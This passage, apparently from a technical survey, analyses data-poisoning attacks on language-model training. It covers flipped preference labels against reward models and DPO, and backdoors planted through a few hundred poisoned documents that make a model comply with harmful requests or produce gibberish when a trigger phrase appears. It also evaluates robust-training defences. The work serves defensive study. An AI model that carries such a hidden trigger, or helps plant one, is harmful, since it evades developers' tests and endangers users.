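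For newer models, *PoisonBench* (2025) reports a log-linear relation between the amount of poisoned data and its effect, which suggests that the effect rises smoothly, with no threshold below which poisoned pairs are harmless.

### Why one target costs so little

The number of flips depends on g†, the honest data's gradient at the target, and honest pairs irrelevant to the attacker's aim add nothing to g†. Suppose that in the earlier set of 100,000 preference pairs, 50 of which concern one company, every pair compares a long answer with a short one. In each of those 50, one answer praises the company and the other does not mention it. Long answers won half of the 100,000 comparisons, and answers with praise won half of the 50. Suppose also that the reward model has separate features for length and praise, and that the two are unrelated in the data.

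The attacker has to flip 40,000 labels to raise the predicted win rate of long answers to 90%, but only 20 to do the same for answers that praise the company. Both attacks corrupt 40% of the relevant pairs, but 20 labels are only 0.02% of the dataset. If the dataset grows to a million pairs and none of the new ones mention the company, the first attack takes 400,000 flips and the second still takes 20.

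The theory and the experiments therefore agree. The 90 flipped labels in the chatbot data fit this account because they were concentrated on answers similar to the promoted one.

In the company example, an attacker who can only add pairs would need 200, ten times the number of flips, because the 50 honest pairs stay in place. Adding pairs becomes more effective than flipping them on topics that the honest data hardly covers, which is also why corrupting rare features takes few pairs.

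The example assumed that the model can change how it scores answers about the company without changing its other scores. In a model with few weights, raising one answer's score may also change many others, and honest pairs on other subjects then counteract the change. This may be why the linear reward model for Amazon reviews needed 10% of labels flipped to reach the result that the neural network reached at 5%. Choosing the linear model would have lowered accuracy on clean data only slightly, from 92.3% to 91.5%.

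### Damage that reaches the language model

Chatbot users interact with a language model trained on the reward model's scores, and an attack on the reward model can weaken during that training. Wu and colleagues tested this by using their poisoned reward models to train a language model. With 1% of the labels flipped, the language model chose the promoted answer 93% of the time, compared with less than 1% without the attack. With 5% flipped, it did so 99% of the time. In this test they promoted a randomly chosen answer instead of the worst one, which should be easier, so the attack had lost some of its strength between the reward model and the language model.

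Baumgärtner and colleagues found that training can also amplify an attack. They had a language model write 32 answers to each prompt, then trained it on the answer the reward model scored highest. They repeated this cycle three times. In most experiments, one round was enough to double the frequency of answers with the attacker's message, and further rounds generally raised it more. However, the attacker's answers were also in the data first used to teach the language model to answer questions. When the researchers used separate data for the two models, the attack became less effective.

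In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) poisoned the successive stages of training separately and together. In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from 24,500 example answers, including 4,500 refusals of harmful requests. In the second, it trains either with DPO or with a reward model and PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. The attack aimed to plant a backdoor that would make the model comply with harmful requests containing a certain phrase. The researchers measured its success by reading the final model's outputs and counting the share of these requests it answered.

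Poisoning 2% of the refusals, or 90 examples, gave the backdoor a success rate above 90% right after fine-tuning, but clean PPO training then reduced it to almost zero. Corrupting only the reward model's data also failed, even with 5% of the preference pairs flipped. When the two attacks were combined, the backdoor survived in the larger models among the four tested. The smallest, with 1.7 billion parameters, resisted the combined attack too, so a developer who tests for poisoning only on a small model could be falsely reassured.

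A likely reason is that reinforcement learning can only reward answers that the language model writes. A model trained to refuse almost never writes a harmful answer, so the high score the reward model would give one has little effect. Poisoned fine-tuning data makes the language model sometimes write such answers when the phrase is present, and the corrupted reward model can then reinforce them. Wu and colleagues' language model could probably already write something close to the promoted answer, so their attack would not have faced this obstacle.

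PPO was already known to be difficult to poison. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2024), which Sanderson and colleagues cite on this difficulty, had planted a similar backdoor through preference data. GRPO, a newer method, gives attackers even less opportunity because in its usual form it scores answers with fixed rules, such as whether a calculation is correct, and uses no preference labels that an attacker could corrupt. Such rules are much harder to write for harmlessness or tone, where developers still depend on preferences.

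### Corrupted pairs in DPO

DPO has no separate reward model, so an attack does not have to pass through one to reach the policy. In the same 1.7-billion-parameter model that resisted PPO poisoning, Sanderson and colleagues reached 92.8% success by flipping 1.5% of the DPO pairs, and 100% by flipping 2%. They chose the pairs at random from those available, so an attacker who selects the most influential ones may need fewer. *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) reported that 0.5% was enough, whereas earlier attacks through PPO had needed 3–4%.

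In contrast, theoretical work by Nika and colleagues had concluded that DPO becomes harder to poison, relative to reward-model training, the farther the target lies from the reference model. Their comparison rests on the lower limit that vanishes for large datasets, and it assumes that the second stage of the reward-model route finds the best possible answers under the corrupted rewards. PPO does not search that thoroughly, and the experiments suggest that this makes it harder to poison.

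Poisoning the fine-tuning data can also reduce the number of preference pairs an attacker must corrupt in DPO. Poisoning the fine-tuning data alone failed, because clean DPO training removed the backdoor even when 4% of the refusals were poisoned. But poisoning 0.5% of the refusals and flipping 1% of the DPO pairs gave 100% success, while poisoning 2% of the refusals and flipping 0.5% of the pairs gave only 60.8%. Sanderson and colleagues present the first combination as splitting a fixed budget of 1.5% between two stages, but the two percentages are of different totals, and 0.5% of the refusals is only about 23 examples. The result shows that a couple of dozen poisoned examples in fine-tuning can replace some of the poison in DPO, but not how an attacker should divide a fixed number of examples between the two stages.

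The authors call the wider pattern a "single-attacker illusion", meaning that a developer who tests each stage alone will underestimate the danger to the whole pipeline. This describes the PPO results well, since each attack failed alone, but it describes the DPO results less well, since corrupting 2% of the pairs was enough by itself.

The order of the stages also matters. When a model went through fine-tuning, then DPO, then PPO, a clean DPO stage suppressed most of the backdoor from fine-tuning, and PPO with a corrupted reward model did not restore it. A backdoor planted during DPO persisted into the PPO stage, which also used a corrupted reward model. In a separate test, two attackers, unaware of each other, poisoned different stages with different trigger phrases. How well each phrase worked depended mostly on how easily its stage could be poisoned, and when a request contained both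 phrases, the one from the later stage had the stronger effect.

Some DPO attacks are less effective. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes a test in which 10% of the pairs trained the model to express a negative view of AI whenever the subject came up, even if the user had not asked for an opinion. The model learned to assign a higher probability to the attacker's answer than to the alternative, but this preference only partly carried over to what it wrote on new prompts.

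The authors suggest that this happens because DPO's penalty depends on the gap between the probabilities of two answers, which training can widen without making the preferred answer likely. Suppose both answers start with a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰. If training lowers the preferred one to 10⁻⁴¹ and the rejected one to 10⁻⁴⁵, the preferred answer is now 10,000 times as likely as the rejected one, but less likely than it was before training. A test that only compares the two probabilities would count this attack as a success.

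The flipped pairs of Sanderson and colleagues worked much better at a fifth of the dose. A plausible explanation is that every language model learns to comply with requests before safety training, so the attack only had to restore that behaviour. Volunteering an opinion is much further from a model's normal behaviour, and an answer that the model almost never writes stays rare even after its probability has risen many times over.

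## Why a small fixed number of examples can plant a hidden exception

The attack on the company took only 20 flips because just 50 honest pairs mentioned the company. An attacker who can add examples may instead choose a feature that no honest example contains, such as a meaningless phrase. The number of corrupted examples needed then hardly depends on the size of the dataset, at least for simple behaviours in the models that researchers have tested.

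### What counts as a backdoor

The trigger of a backdoor is the feature that activates the hidden exception. Let f be the trained model, x an ordinary input and x + t the same input with the trigger added. **Clean accuracy** is the share of ordinary inputs for which f(x) is correct, and the **attack success rate** is the share for which f(x + t) is the output the attacker wanted. A successful backdoor has a high attack success rate and keeps clean accuracy about the same as it would be without the attack.

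A general shift changes f(x) itself, so average test scores reveal it. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted a share ε of the training text of language models and measured the damage by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word (a model that gives 20 possible words equal probability has a perplexity of 20). Perplexity on clean text rose roughly as a power of ε. In smooth models the power should be 2, because the weights move in proportion to ε and the loss is flat at its lowest point. But the measured powers were not whole numbers, and they changed with model size and training time.

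A backdoor leaves much less trace in such a test. If a fraction q of the test inputs contain the trigger, wrong answers to those inputs can lower accuracy by at most q, and q is zero if the trigger is a phrase that only the attacker uses. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) compared a backdoored 6.9-billion-parameter model with the clean original on eight standard benchmarks, and no score differed by more than one percentage point.

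### The same 250 documents at every model size

In their main experiment, Souly and colleagues poisoned the data used for pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text, mostly from the web. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. The standard amount of text was 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter, so the largest models saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers mixed each training set with 100, 250 or 500 documents in which gibberish followed a trigger phrase, and they ran every combination three times.

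They then had the models continue ordinary passages with and without the trigger. If the trigger raised the continuation's perplexity by 50, the text was noticeably degraded. With 250 documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, while 100 documents never worked. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the standard training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. At the 0.1% that earlier work had assumed, an attacker would need about 155,000 documents of the same length for the largest model.

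Larger models also had more data, so the number of poisoned examples needed could have stayed constant because two effects cancelled out, with extra clean text diluting the poison but larger models learning from fewer examples. To separate these effects, the team also trained the two smallest model sizes on half and double the standard amount of text. The attack worked about equally well, which suggests that dilution is weak, though the test covered only a fourfold range of data.

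In an experiment that needed less compute, the researchers resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a checkpoint halfway through. Here the trigger made the model switch from English to German. The researchers varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success again tracked the number of poisoned examples the model had seen so far.

They found the same in fine-tuning. They trained the chatbot Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present and to refuse them otherwise. When the clean data increased from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success rose only from about 30 to 34, according to a curve fitted to the results. Phrases that merely resembled the trigger seldom set off the backdoor. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, a backdoor that switched languages needed between 50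 and 90 poisoned examples to pass 80% success, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

The Llama experiment increased the clean data by adding harmless instructions, while always keeping the number of ordinary refusals equal to the number of poisoned examples. It therefore shows that unrelated data does not dilute the poison, but not how much protection a developer would gain by adding refusals.

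In April 2026, Bowers and colleagues found the same near-constant count for a safety classifier. A few dozen poisoned examples were enough at every training-set size they tried. Huang and colleagues found large errors after poisoning 1% of the training data of a classifier designed for continual updates.

### A model with one rare feature

A small logistic model shows why the size of the dataset can drop out. Suppose a safety classifier computes

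p(harmful) = σ(s + vt)

where s is the score from everything else in the text, t is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if not, and v is the trigger's weight. With y = 1 for the label "harmful" and y = 0 for "harmless", the gradient of the loss with respect to v is

Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ) tᵢ

Every example without the trigger has t = 0 and adds nothing to this sum, so a million clean examples without the trigger have no more effect on v than ten.

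Suppose that the classifier has learned from honest data to give a certain kind of harmful text a score of s = 4, or a 98% probability of being harmful. The attacker adds m texts of this kind that contain the trigger and carry the label "harmless". Each of them pulls v down, and only the developer's usual precautions against large weights hold it back. If the developer adds a penalty of v²/2 to the total loss, v settles where

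−v = m σ(4 + v)

With m = 8, the solution is v = −4, and the trigger lowers the probability to 50%. With m = 32, it is v = −5.6, and the probability falls to 17%. The equation does not include the number of honest examples. The corrupted texts also affect the weights behind s, but so does all the honest data, so verdicts on ordinary text barely change.

Now suppose that c honest texts of the same kind also contain the trigger and carry the correct label, "harmful". Setting the gradient to zero, and ignoring the penalty, gives

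p(harmless, with trigger) = m / (m + c)

The attack's success depends on the **local fraction**, the corrupted share of the examples that have the feature. With 50 corrupted texts, the local fraction is 100% if there are no counterexamples, 50% if there are 50, and 10% if there are 450. Honest texts that contain the trigger but are harmless give no protection, because their labels agree with the attacker's.

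The poisoned percentage of the whole dataset matters again when honest counterexamples appear at a steady rate. In that case, c grows with the dataset, so the attacker must increase m with it to keep the same local fraction.

### Evidence for the rare-feature account

Image classifiers behave much as the toy model predicts. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) trained 100,000 models on random halves of an image dataset in which 1% of the images contained a trigger. The more corrupted images a half included, the more strongly the model favoured the attacker's label on images with the trigger. Its output on clean images did not change.

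For linear classifiers, Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, prove that a single corrupted example is enough if its feature vector is longer than

½ (nτR + √(n²τ²R² + 4/C))

Here n is the number of training examples and R is the greatest length of an honest one. The constant C sets how heavily training penalizes errors relative to large weights, and τ limits how closely any honest example may line up with the corrupted one. If the honest data has no component in the corrupted direction, τ is 0, the expression reduces to 1/√C, which does not depend on n, and the classifier's predictions on honest data stay exactly the same. If τ is above 0, the required length grows in proportion to n, so a developer who limits the length of feature vectors can block the attack once the dataset is large enough. The attacker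 must also be able to add a large multiple of the corrupted example to later inputs, which is harder with text than with raw numbers.

*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) analyses a trigger that shifts inputs along a direction in which honest data also varies. The attacker can then poison a smaller share ε of the data by using a stronger trigger, meaning one that shifts inputs further. In a linear model, the strength must grow as ε^(−1/2), so cutting the share a hundredfold requires a trigger ten times as strong. If the model also learns which features to use, as neural networks do, the strength must grow only as ε^(−1/4), and the same cut requires a trigger about three times as strong. Accuracy on clean data changes in proportion to ε², which is negligible for small shares.

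This analysis implies that, for a trigger of fixed strength, the attacker must poison a fixed share of the data rather than a constant number of examples. A constant number is therefore enough only when the trigger uses features that are absent or nearly absent from honest data. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (2023) had already reached the related conclusion that a trigger of a given size works best in the direction in which honest data becomes sparse fastest.

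### What later clean training does

In the toy model, clean examples without the trigger don't change v, so later training on them would leave the backdoor intact. Real networks, however, do lose backdoors during clean training. When Souly and colleagues continued Pythia's pretraining on clean text alone, the attack success rate fell slowly. When they fine-tuned Llama on the poisoned examples first, 100,000 subsequent clean examples brought the rate close to zero. This is probably because each weight in a neural network serves many features, so training on other text also disturbs the backdoor.

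Training aimed at the unwanted behaviour worked much faster. The researchers imitated safety training by fine-tuning the language-switching models on German questions with English answers. 100 such examples reduced the attack's success rate to below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 2,000 reduced it almost to zero in Pythia. None of the examples had to contain the trigger, so a developer can weaken a backdoor without knowing what sets it off.

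These were stand-ins for a commercial model's training. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained poisoned models into AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer, with a fuller sequence of clean fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. DPO left the backdoor's success almost unchanged, and reinforcement learning lowered it slightly at most. Clean DPO had removed the backdoors that Sanderson and colleagues planted in fine-tuning data, so whether a backdoor survives seems to depend heavily on how and where the attacker planted it.

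### Are larger models easier to poison?

If larger models learn from fewer examples, they should also need fewer to learn a backdoor. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, fine-tuned 24 open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on datasets of 5,000 examples, of which 0.5% to 2% were harmful. Larger models learned more of the bad behaviour from answers to dangerous requests and from politically slanted articles. Only one test used a backdoor, which made the model write insecure code. Larger models tended to learn more of that behaviour too, but the trend was not statistically significant (p = 0.13 after five passes through the data).

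The Gemma 2 family probably showed the opposite trend, with larger models less affected. Without that family, the result for the backdoor becomes significant after the first pass, but dropping a family because of its results weakens the test. Every dataset had 5,000 examples, so the experiments also cannot separate the effect of the number of harmful examples from the effect of their share. The smallest number tested was 25, or 0.5%, a far larger share than in the pretraining experiments.

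Hu and colleagues found a steeper trend. They trained models of three sizes on the same amount of pretraining text, with 0.1% of it poisoned, and gave each finished agent 32 attempts at every prompt. With one kind of trigger, at least one attempt produced the attacker's action on 13% of prompts for the model with 0.6 billion parameters, 52% for 1.7 billion and 93% for 4 billion.

Larger models can also lose the effects of poisoning more easily. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes an attack that made models prefer one named entity to another, without any trigger. After clean instruction tuning, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, while those with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15%. Ordinary training data may counteract a general preference like this more directly than it counteracts a hidden exception.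 Greater model size probably helps an attacker who plants a backdoor, but the evidence does not show that it helps with every kind of poisoning.

### How constant is the number?

Anthropic, which took part in the pretraining study, says the study's finding concerns "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". A model has to learn only one crude response to produce gibberish or switch to German. Models have needed many more examples to learn more complicated behaviour.

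In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) ran 161 fine-tunings of a 4-billion-parameter agent to plant a hidden unwanted action, varying the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately. No run succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, and success became common only from about 1,000. At one setting, 750 examples made up 49% of the data. The poisoned share alone had no consistent relation to success. These results support counting examples instead of percentages, but the count needed was several times the 250 documents that are enough to make a model produce gibberish. The runs also covered only a fourfold range of clean data.

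Clean examples also kept the exception narrow in these runs. When poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, 31 of the 36 successfully backdoored models performed the unwanted action on at most 2% of inputs without the trigger. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, only 7 of 27 did. If most of the training examples show the unwanted action, a model can fit many of them by always performing it. The backdoor then becomes a general change in behaviour, which ordinary tests can detect.

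Hu and colleagues also tried much smaller doses, using a trigger that was harder to exploit. When 0.1% of the data was poisoned, the 4-billion-parameter agent performed the attacker's action at least once in 32 attempts on 20% of prompts. With 200 times fewer poisoned documents, the figure was only 1.4%, although this dose of 2,500 was still ten times the 250 that sufficed for gibberish. The comparison with gibberish is rough, because they ran each small dose only once and measured success after clean training that may have weakened the backdoor.

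The number of corrupted examples needed also depends on how the developer trains the model. In the toy model, if training passes through the data once in batches of B examples, each corrupted example can move v by at most η/B, where η is the learning rate. All m together can move it by at most ηm/B. This limit depends on the learning rate but not on the size of the dataset. Souly and colleagues' results on GPT-3.5 Turbo point in the same direction. Cutting the learning rate sixteenfold raised the number needed for 80% success from 20 to 90, though the number would have risen sixteenfold if this limit alone determined it. A penalty on large weights that the developer scales up with the dataset would also make the required number grow.

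An attack's success also depends on chance. In one setting of the *SilentCall* experiments, four runs that differed only in random seed had success rates from 23% to 99.7%. A single run near the threshold is therefore a poor guide to how many examples an attacker needs.

Nobody has shown that the number of poisoned examples needed stays constant for today's leading models, which are much larger than 13 billion parameters. A larger corpus could make the attack harder in one way, because a trigger phrase that never occurs in 260 billion tokens may occur in a corpus a hundred times as large. In pretraining, nearly every occurrence in clean text is a counterexample, since the phrase is followed by ordinary text instead of gibberish.

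Fewer experiments have tested safety classifiers. Bowers and colleagues varied the size of the training set only fourfold, and tested the classifier closest to a production system at a single size, with one run for each number of poisoned examples. Those runs show that such a classifier can learn an exception from roughly a hundred poisoned examples or fewer, but they do not show whether that number would stay the same if the training set were ten times as large. If it does, collecting more data will not protect a classifier, though dividing the data among separately trained models might.

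## Limiting how much each training example counts

A developer can change the training rule so that suspicious examples count for less, or for nothing. Most such rules treat an example as suspicious when the model fits it badly. This works against scattered mistakes and single extreme points. But when many corrupted examples follow the same pattern, the model may learn to fit them, and the rule then treats the clean examples as suspicious.

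### Clipping single gradients

Gradient clipping shortens any gradient g that is longer than a limit C and keeps its direction:

g ← g · min(1, C/‖g‖)

Developers routinely clip the average gradient of a batch, which steadies training but still lets one example dominate the average. To limit each example's influence, they have to clip its gradient to a maximum norm, C, before averaging, which takes more computation. Hoang's single-point attack then fails, because one example among 10,000 can contribute at most C/10,000 to the average.

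The main objection to any per-example limit is that the contributions of corrupted examples can add up. If each of n training examples is limited to C, then K corrupted examples that pull the same way can contribute up to KC/n to the average, which is εC, where ε = K/n is the corrupted fraction. With C = 1 and n = 10,000, one corrupted example contributes at most 0.0001, but 500 that pull the same way contribute up to 0.05.

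Clipping multiplies the number of texts an attacker needs to plant a backdoor by a fixed factor. In the toy safety classifier of the previous section, 8 texts with the trigger were enough to lower the probability of "harmful" from 98% to 50%. At that point, each text contributes a gradient of 0.5 to the trigger's weight. If the developer clips this gradient at 0.1, the attacker needs 40 texts instead of 8, however many honest examples there are. Clipping also reduces the influence of honest examples of a rare kind of harm by the same factor, so the classifier needs more of them.

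Clipping can make a general shift worse. Take the 1,000 comparisons in which 50 coordinated flips raised the wins of long answers from 500 to 550. Ordinary training predicts a 55% win rate. If p is the predicted rate, each win by a long answer pulls p up with a gradient of 1 − p, and each loss pulls it down with a gradient of p. Suppose the developer clips both at 0.5. Once p exceeds 0.5, only the losses reach the limit, and the pulls balance where

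550 (1 − p) = 450 × 0.5

The solution is p = 0.59, so clipping has nearly doubled the attacker's effect. Clipping moves the estimate towards whichever side has the majority, which helps when the errors are random and the true majority is clear. If random flips have lowered a true win rate of 90% to 86%, the same clipping gives 92%, which is closer to the true rate.

In *wDPO*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) apply a softer limit to DPO. They found that, late in ordinary training, fewer than 30% of the pairs supplied more than half the total gradient energy. Their method takes a high quantile τ of the losses in each batch and moves any loss ℓ above it part of the way down to τ, giving (1 − a)ℓ + aτ, with a between 0 and 1. If a and τ are held fixed, this multiplies the pair's gradient by 1 − a. After the first 30% of training, the method also partly reverses the labels of a few pairs that are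 least probable under the model. Liu and colleagues report gains on safety data with natural and synthetic label noise. If the model has already learned coordinated flips, however, the label correction could reverse honest labels.

### Corrupted labels as sparse outliers

Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, treat corrupted labels as sparse outliers, meaning errors that may be large but affect few pairs. Their method, R³M, gives each pair i its own correction δᵢ. Write gapᵢ for the reward of the recorded winner minus that of the loser. The loss for the pair is

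−log σ(gapᵢ + δᵢ) + λ|δᵢ|

A large δᵢ explains away a label that the rewards make improbable. The second term, an ℓ1 penalty, charges for each correction and so keeps most of them at zero. For fixed rewards, the best correction is

δᵢ = max(log(1/λ − 1) − gapᵢ, 0)

Substituting this back into the loss makes the gradient on the gap equal to the smaller of λ and 1 − p, where p is the probability that the rewards alone give to the recorded label. R³M is therefore a form of gradient clipping. With λ = 0.5, it also predicts a 59% win rate for the long answers in the example. It assigns a positive correction to all 450 wins by short answers, which are all honest labels, and to none of the 50 flipped labels.

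The guarantee concerns a simplified setting with finitely many prompts and answers, each pair of which has its own reward. If s of the n labels are corrupted and m is the number of prompt–answer combinations, the mean squared error in the reward gaps is, with high probability, at most

(4/γ²) (4s/n + C₀m/n)

Here C₀ is a constant, and γ is at most 1/4. The rewards and the true corrections must stay within fixed limits, and γ shrinks as those limits widen. If s grows more slowly than n, the bound falls to zero as data accumulates, so the method is consistent. The bound stays above zero if the attacker corrupts a fixed share of the data. With 5% corrupted, it allows a typical error of 3.6 in the gap, which is enough to change a predicted probability from 50% to 97%.

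The theorem's guarantee applies equally to ordinary maximum-likelihood training, so it does not show that the corrections help. The theorem sets λ to 1 in units of the per-pair loss above, and at that value the formula for δᵢ gives zero for every pair, which makes R³M identical to ordinary training.

Averaging the error over all pairs can also hide an attack on one target. In the earlier company example, the 20 flips change the reward gap by 2.2 on the 50 pairs about the company, but the root-mean-square error over all 100,000 pairs is 0.05. A sublinear number of corrupted labels can leave a large error on a rare subject while the average error goes to zero.

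Bukharin and colleagues tested R³M on three simulated robots with several kinds of careless annotators. In the harshest test, they flipped the labels on the pairs whose true rewards differed most. With about 6% of labels flipped, the HalfCheetah robot reached 94% of the return it could get from the true reward when they used ordinary training, and 90% when they used R³M. With about 25% flipped, it reached 9% with ordinary training and 21% with R³M. R³M did better than ordinary training in nearly every other setting, but neither method preserved much of the robots' performance at the highest rate of such flips.

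They also applied it to Llama-2 7B, without adding any errors to the data. A judge model preferred the trained model's answers over the starting model's in 64% of dialogues, compared with 60% for DPO. On summaries, the figures were 62% and 58%. A cruder method, which trains once, deletes doubtful pairs and trains again, did slightly better on summaries but worse than DPO on dialogue.

### Trimming the pairs that fit worst

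A developer can also leave out the worst-fitting pairs altogether. Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2026), in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, consider an adversary who inspects the dataset and changes up to a fraction ε of the pairs, including the answers' features as well as the labels. Their reward model maximises a trimmed likelihood:

max over θ and S of Σ_{i in S} log P_θ(labelᵢ), where S contains (1 − ε)n pairs

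An algorithm alternates between fitting the weights θ and choosing the pairs that are most probable under the fitted model. Before the first fit, it rescales the features and filters out extreme ones, because trimming by likelihood alone does not protect against corrupted features.

The guarantee bounds how much worse the final policy performs than the best one. It assumes rewards that are linear in known features, a very large dataset and a limit on ε that the developer knows. The rate at which the error falls depends on how well the data covers the possible features:

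| Assumption about the data | Growth of the error with ε | Effect of cutting ε from 1% to 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons vary in every direction of the feature space | Almost ε | Almost 100 times smaller |
| Comparisons cover the directions that matter for the best policy | ε^(1/4) | About 3 times smaller |
| A different coverage condition, plus access to gradients of the policy's value | √ε | 10 times smaller |

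The guarantee in the first row requires a coverage constant of at least 5ε. In the dataset with 50 company pairs, only 0.05% of the comparisons vary in praise for the company, so the constant is at most 0.0005 and ε can be at most 0.0001. That allows at most 10 corrupted pairs, but the attack in the example uses 20. The best guarantee is therefore unavailable for the kind of target that is easiest to attack.

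Even where the guarantee holds, trimming may increase the damage. With 550 wins and 450 losses for long answers, and ε correctly set to 5%, trimming keeps the 950 most probable labels, which are all 550 wins and 400 of the losses. The trimmed model then predicts a win rate of 58% instead of 55%. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees an error roughly proportional to ε, not a smaller error than ordinary training. It is also consistent with Wu and colleagues' experiment, where removing the worst-fitting pairs failed to stop coordinated flips. Mandal and colleagues have run only preliminary simulations in a grid world and leave language models to future work.

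### rDPO and Dr. DPO

rDPO and Dr. DPO modify the DPO loss based on a model of noise instead of searching for bad pairs. *TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) describes rDPO as addressing noisy labels, and Dr. DPO as addressing both noisy labels and unreliable answers.

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan proposed rDPO in 2024. It assumes that each label is flipped independently with a known probability c below 1/2. If z is the reward gap in favour of the recorded winner and ℓ(z) = −log σ(z) is the usual penalty, the new loss is

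[(1 − c) ℓ(z) − c ℓ(−z)] / (1 − 2c)

The ℓ(−z) terms cancel when averaged over random flips, leaving exactly the penalty on the clean label. In the one-feature example, rDPO turns an observed win rate q into (q − c)/(1 − 2c). With c = 0.05, it corrects the 86% produced by random flips to the true 90%. But it raises the 55% produced by 50 coordinated flips only to 55.6%, because the formula corrects for flips in both directions and all 50 went the same way.

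Dr. DPO, also from 2024, replaces the average penalty with

−β′ log( average of exp(−ℓᵢ/β′) )

Each pair's gradient then has a weight proportional to p^(1/β′), where p is the probability the model gives to the recorded label, so less probable labels count for less. With β′ = 1, the loss is minus the logarithm of the average p, so minimising it maximises that average. With 550 wins and 450 losses, the average is highest when the model predicts a win with probability 1. The attacker's 50 flips therefore decide the outcome, provided training runs long enough and nothing else limits the reward.

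### Hölder-DPO and the redescending property

A natural reply to the objection about K agreeing examples is to use a redescending loss, which gives extreme points almost no influence, so their number hardly matters. In *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025) set out to show that no earlier DPO loss is redescending and proposed one that is.

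Their argument uses the fact that a flipped pair's influence is proportional to its gradient, evaluated at the weights that clean data would give. As the truly better answer's reward grows, the flipped label becomes less probable, and a redescending loss should let its influence fall to zero. Under DPO, the gradient with respect to the reward gap has size 1 − p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the flipped label, so it rises to 1. Under rDPO it rises to (1 − c)/(1 − 2c), or 1.75 when the assumed flip rate c is 0.3, so the correction for random noise gives such a flip more influence than it has under DPO. Under IPO, another variant of DPO, the influence is unbounded.

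The part of the result that places Dr. DPO in the same class as DPO seems to be wrong. Dr. DPO multiplies each pair's gradient by the weight p^(1/β′), and p^(1/β′)(1 − p) goes to zero as p approaches zero. When the contamination is tiny, the average that normalises the weights comes almost entirely from honest data, so it doesn't cancel this effect. Dr. DPO is therefore redescending by the usual definition of the influence function.

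Hölder-DPO uses a loss based on a robust measure of the difference between two distributions. For each pair it is

−(1 + γ) p^γ + γ p^(1+γ)

The setting γ controls how strongly the method discounts improbable labels, and Fujisawa and colleagues use γ = 2 by default. The gradient on the gap then has size 6p²(1 − p)², where p is the probability the model gives the label. This size is 0.375 for a label with a probability of 50% and about 0.0006 for one with a probability of 1%. Under DPO, it would be 0.99 for the 1% label.

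This can stop an attack that clipping only slows. In the toy classifier, 32 texts with the trigger, labelled "harmless", lowered the probability of "harmful" from 98% to 17%. If the developer uses the same redescending loss and the classifier already recognises such texts as harmful, the probability stays at 98%, because the classifier gives the 32 false labels such low probability that they have little effect on training. However, the equation for the trigger's weight has a second stable solution, at which the probability is 21%. Training could end there if the classifier learns the trigger before it learns the honest pattern. The result with Tukey's biweight also depended on the starting point in this way.

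The guarantee assumes that the corrupted labels have almost no chance under the true model, so that the average of p^γ over them is close to zero. Coordinated outliers may violate this assumption. Honest annotators in the length example chose the long answer half the time, so each flipped label has p = 0.5 and p² = 0.25. At γ = 2, a win and a loss move the prediction equally strongly at every predicted win rate, so 550 wins always outweigh 450 losses, and the prediction moves towards 100%. The loss function discards extreme points but keeps ordinary-looking ones, and in this example it amplifies their effect.

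Fujisawa and colleagues tested the method on random flips and natural noise, where it did well. They flipped 40% of the labels in a multilingual dialogue dataset and had GPT-4 compare each trained model's answers with the preferred answers in the data:

| Method | 8-billion-parameter model | 12-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 58.0% | 60.2% |
| rDPO | 57.4% | 59.9% |
| Dr. DPO | 60.6% | 62.0% |
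| Hölder-DPO | 63.1% | 64.7% |

The method also estimates ε, the corrupted share of the data, without any clean examples. It fits a scale factor that should equal 1 − ε, then flags the estimated corrupted share of the pairs, starting with the least probable. On generated film reviews with 40% of labels flipped, the estimate was only 24%, but 93% of the flagged pairs had flipped labels.

Such estimates depend heavily on the method. In Anthropic's widely used dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues, Hölder-DPO flagged about 25% of the pairs, whereas R³M gave a positive correction to 1.2%. Removing the pairs that Hölder-DPO flagged improved every training method tested. Many of these pairs concerned requests that a model should refuse, but both answers supplied information and annotators ranked them inconsistently. A developer who deletes such pairs automatically may therefore lose much of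 the data on harmful requests.

### Trim-K and Soft-Trim-K

All the rules so far ask whether a label is plausible, which coordinated flips can distort. In October 2026, *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* proposed a rule that ignores the labels. It gives each pair an impact score, the length of the fixed gradient shift that a flip causes in log-linear DPO:

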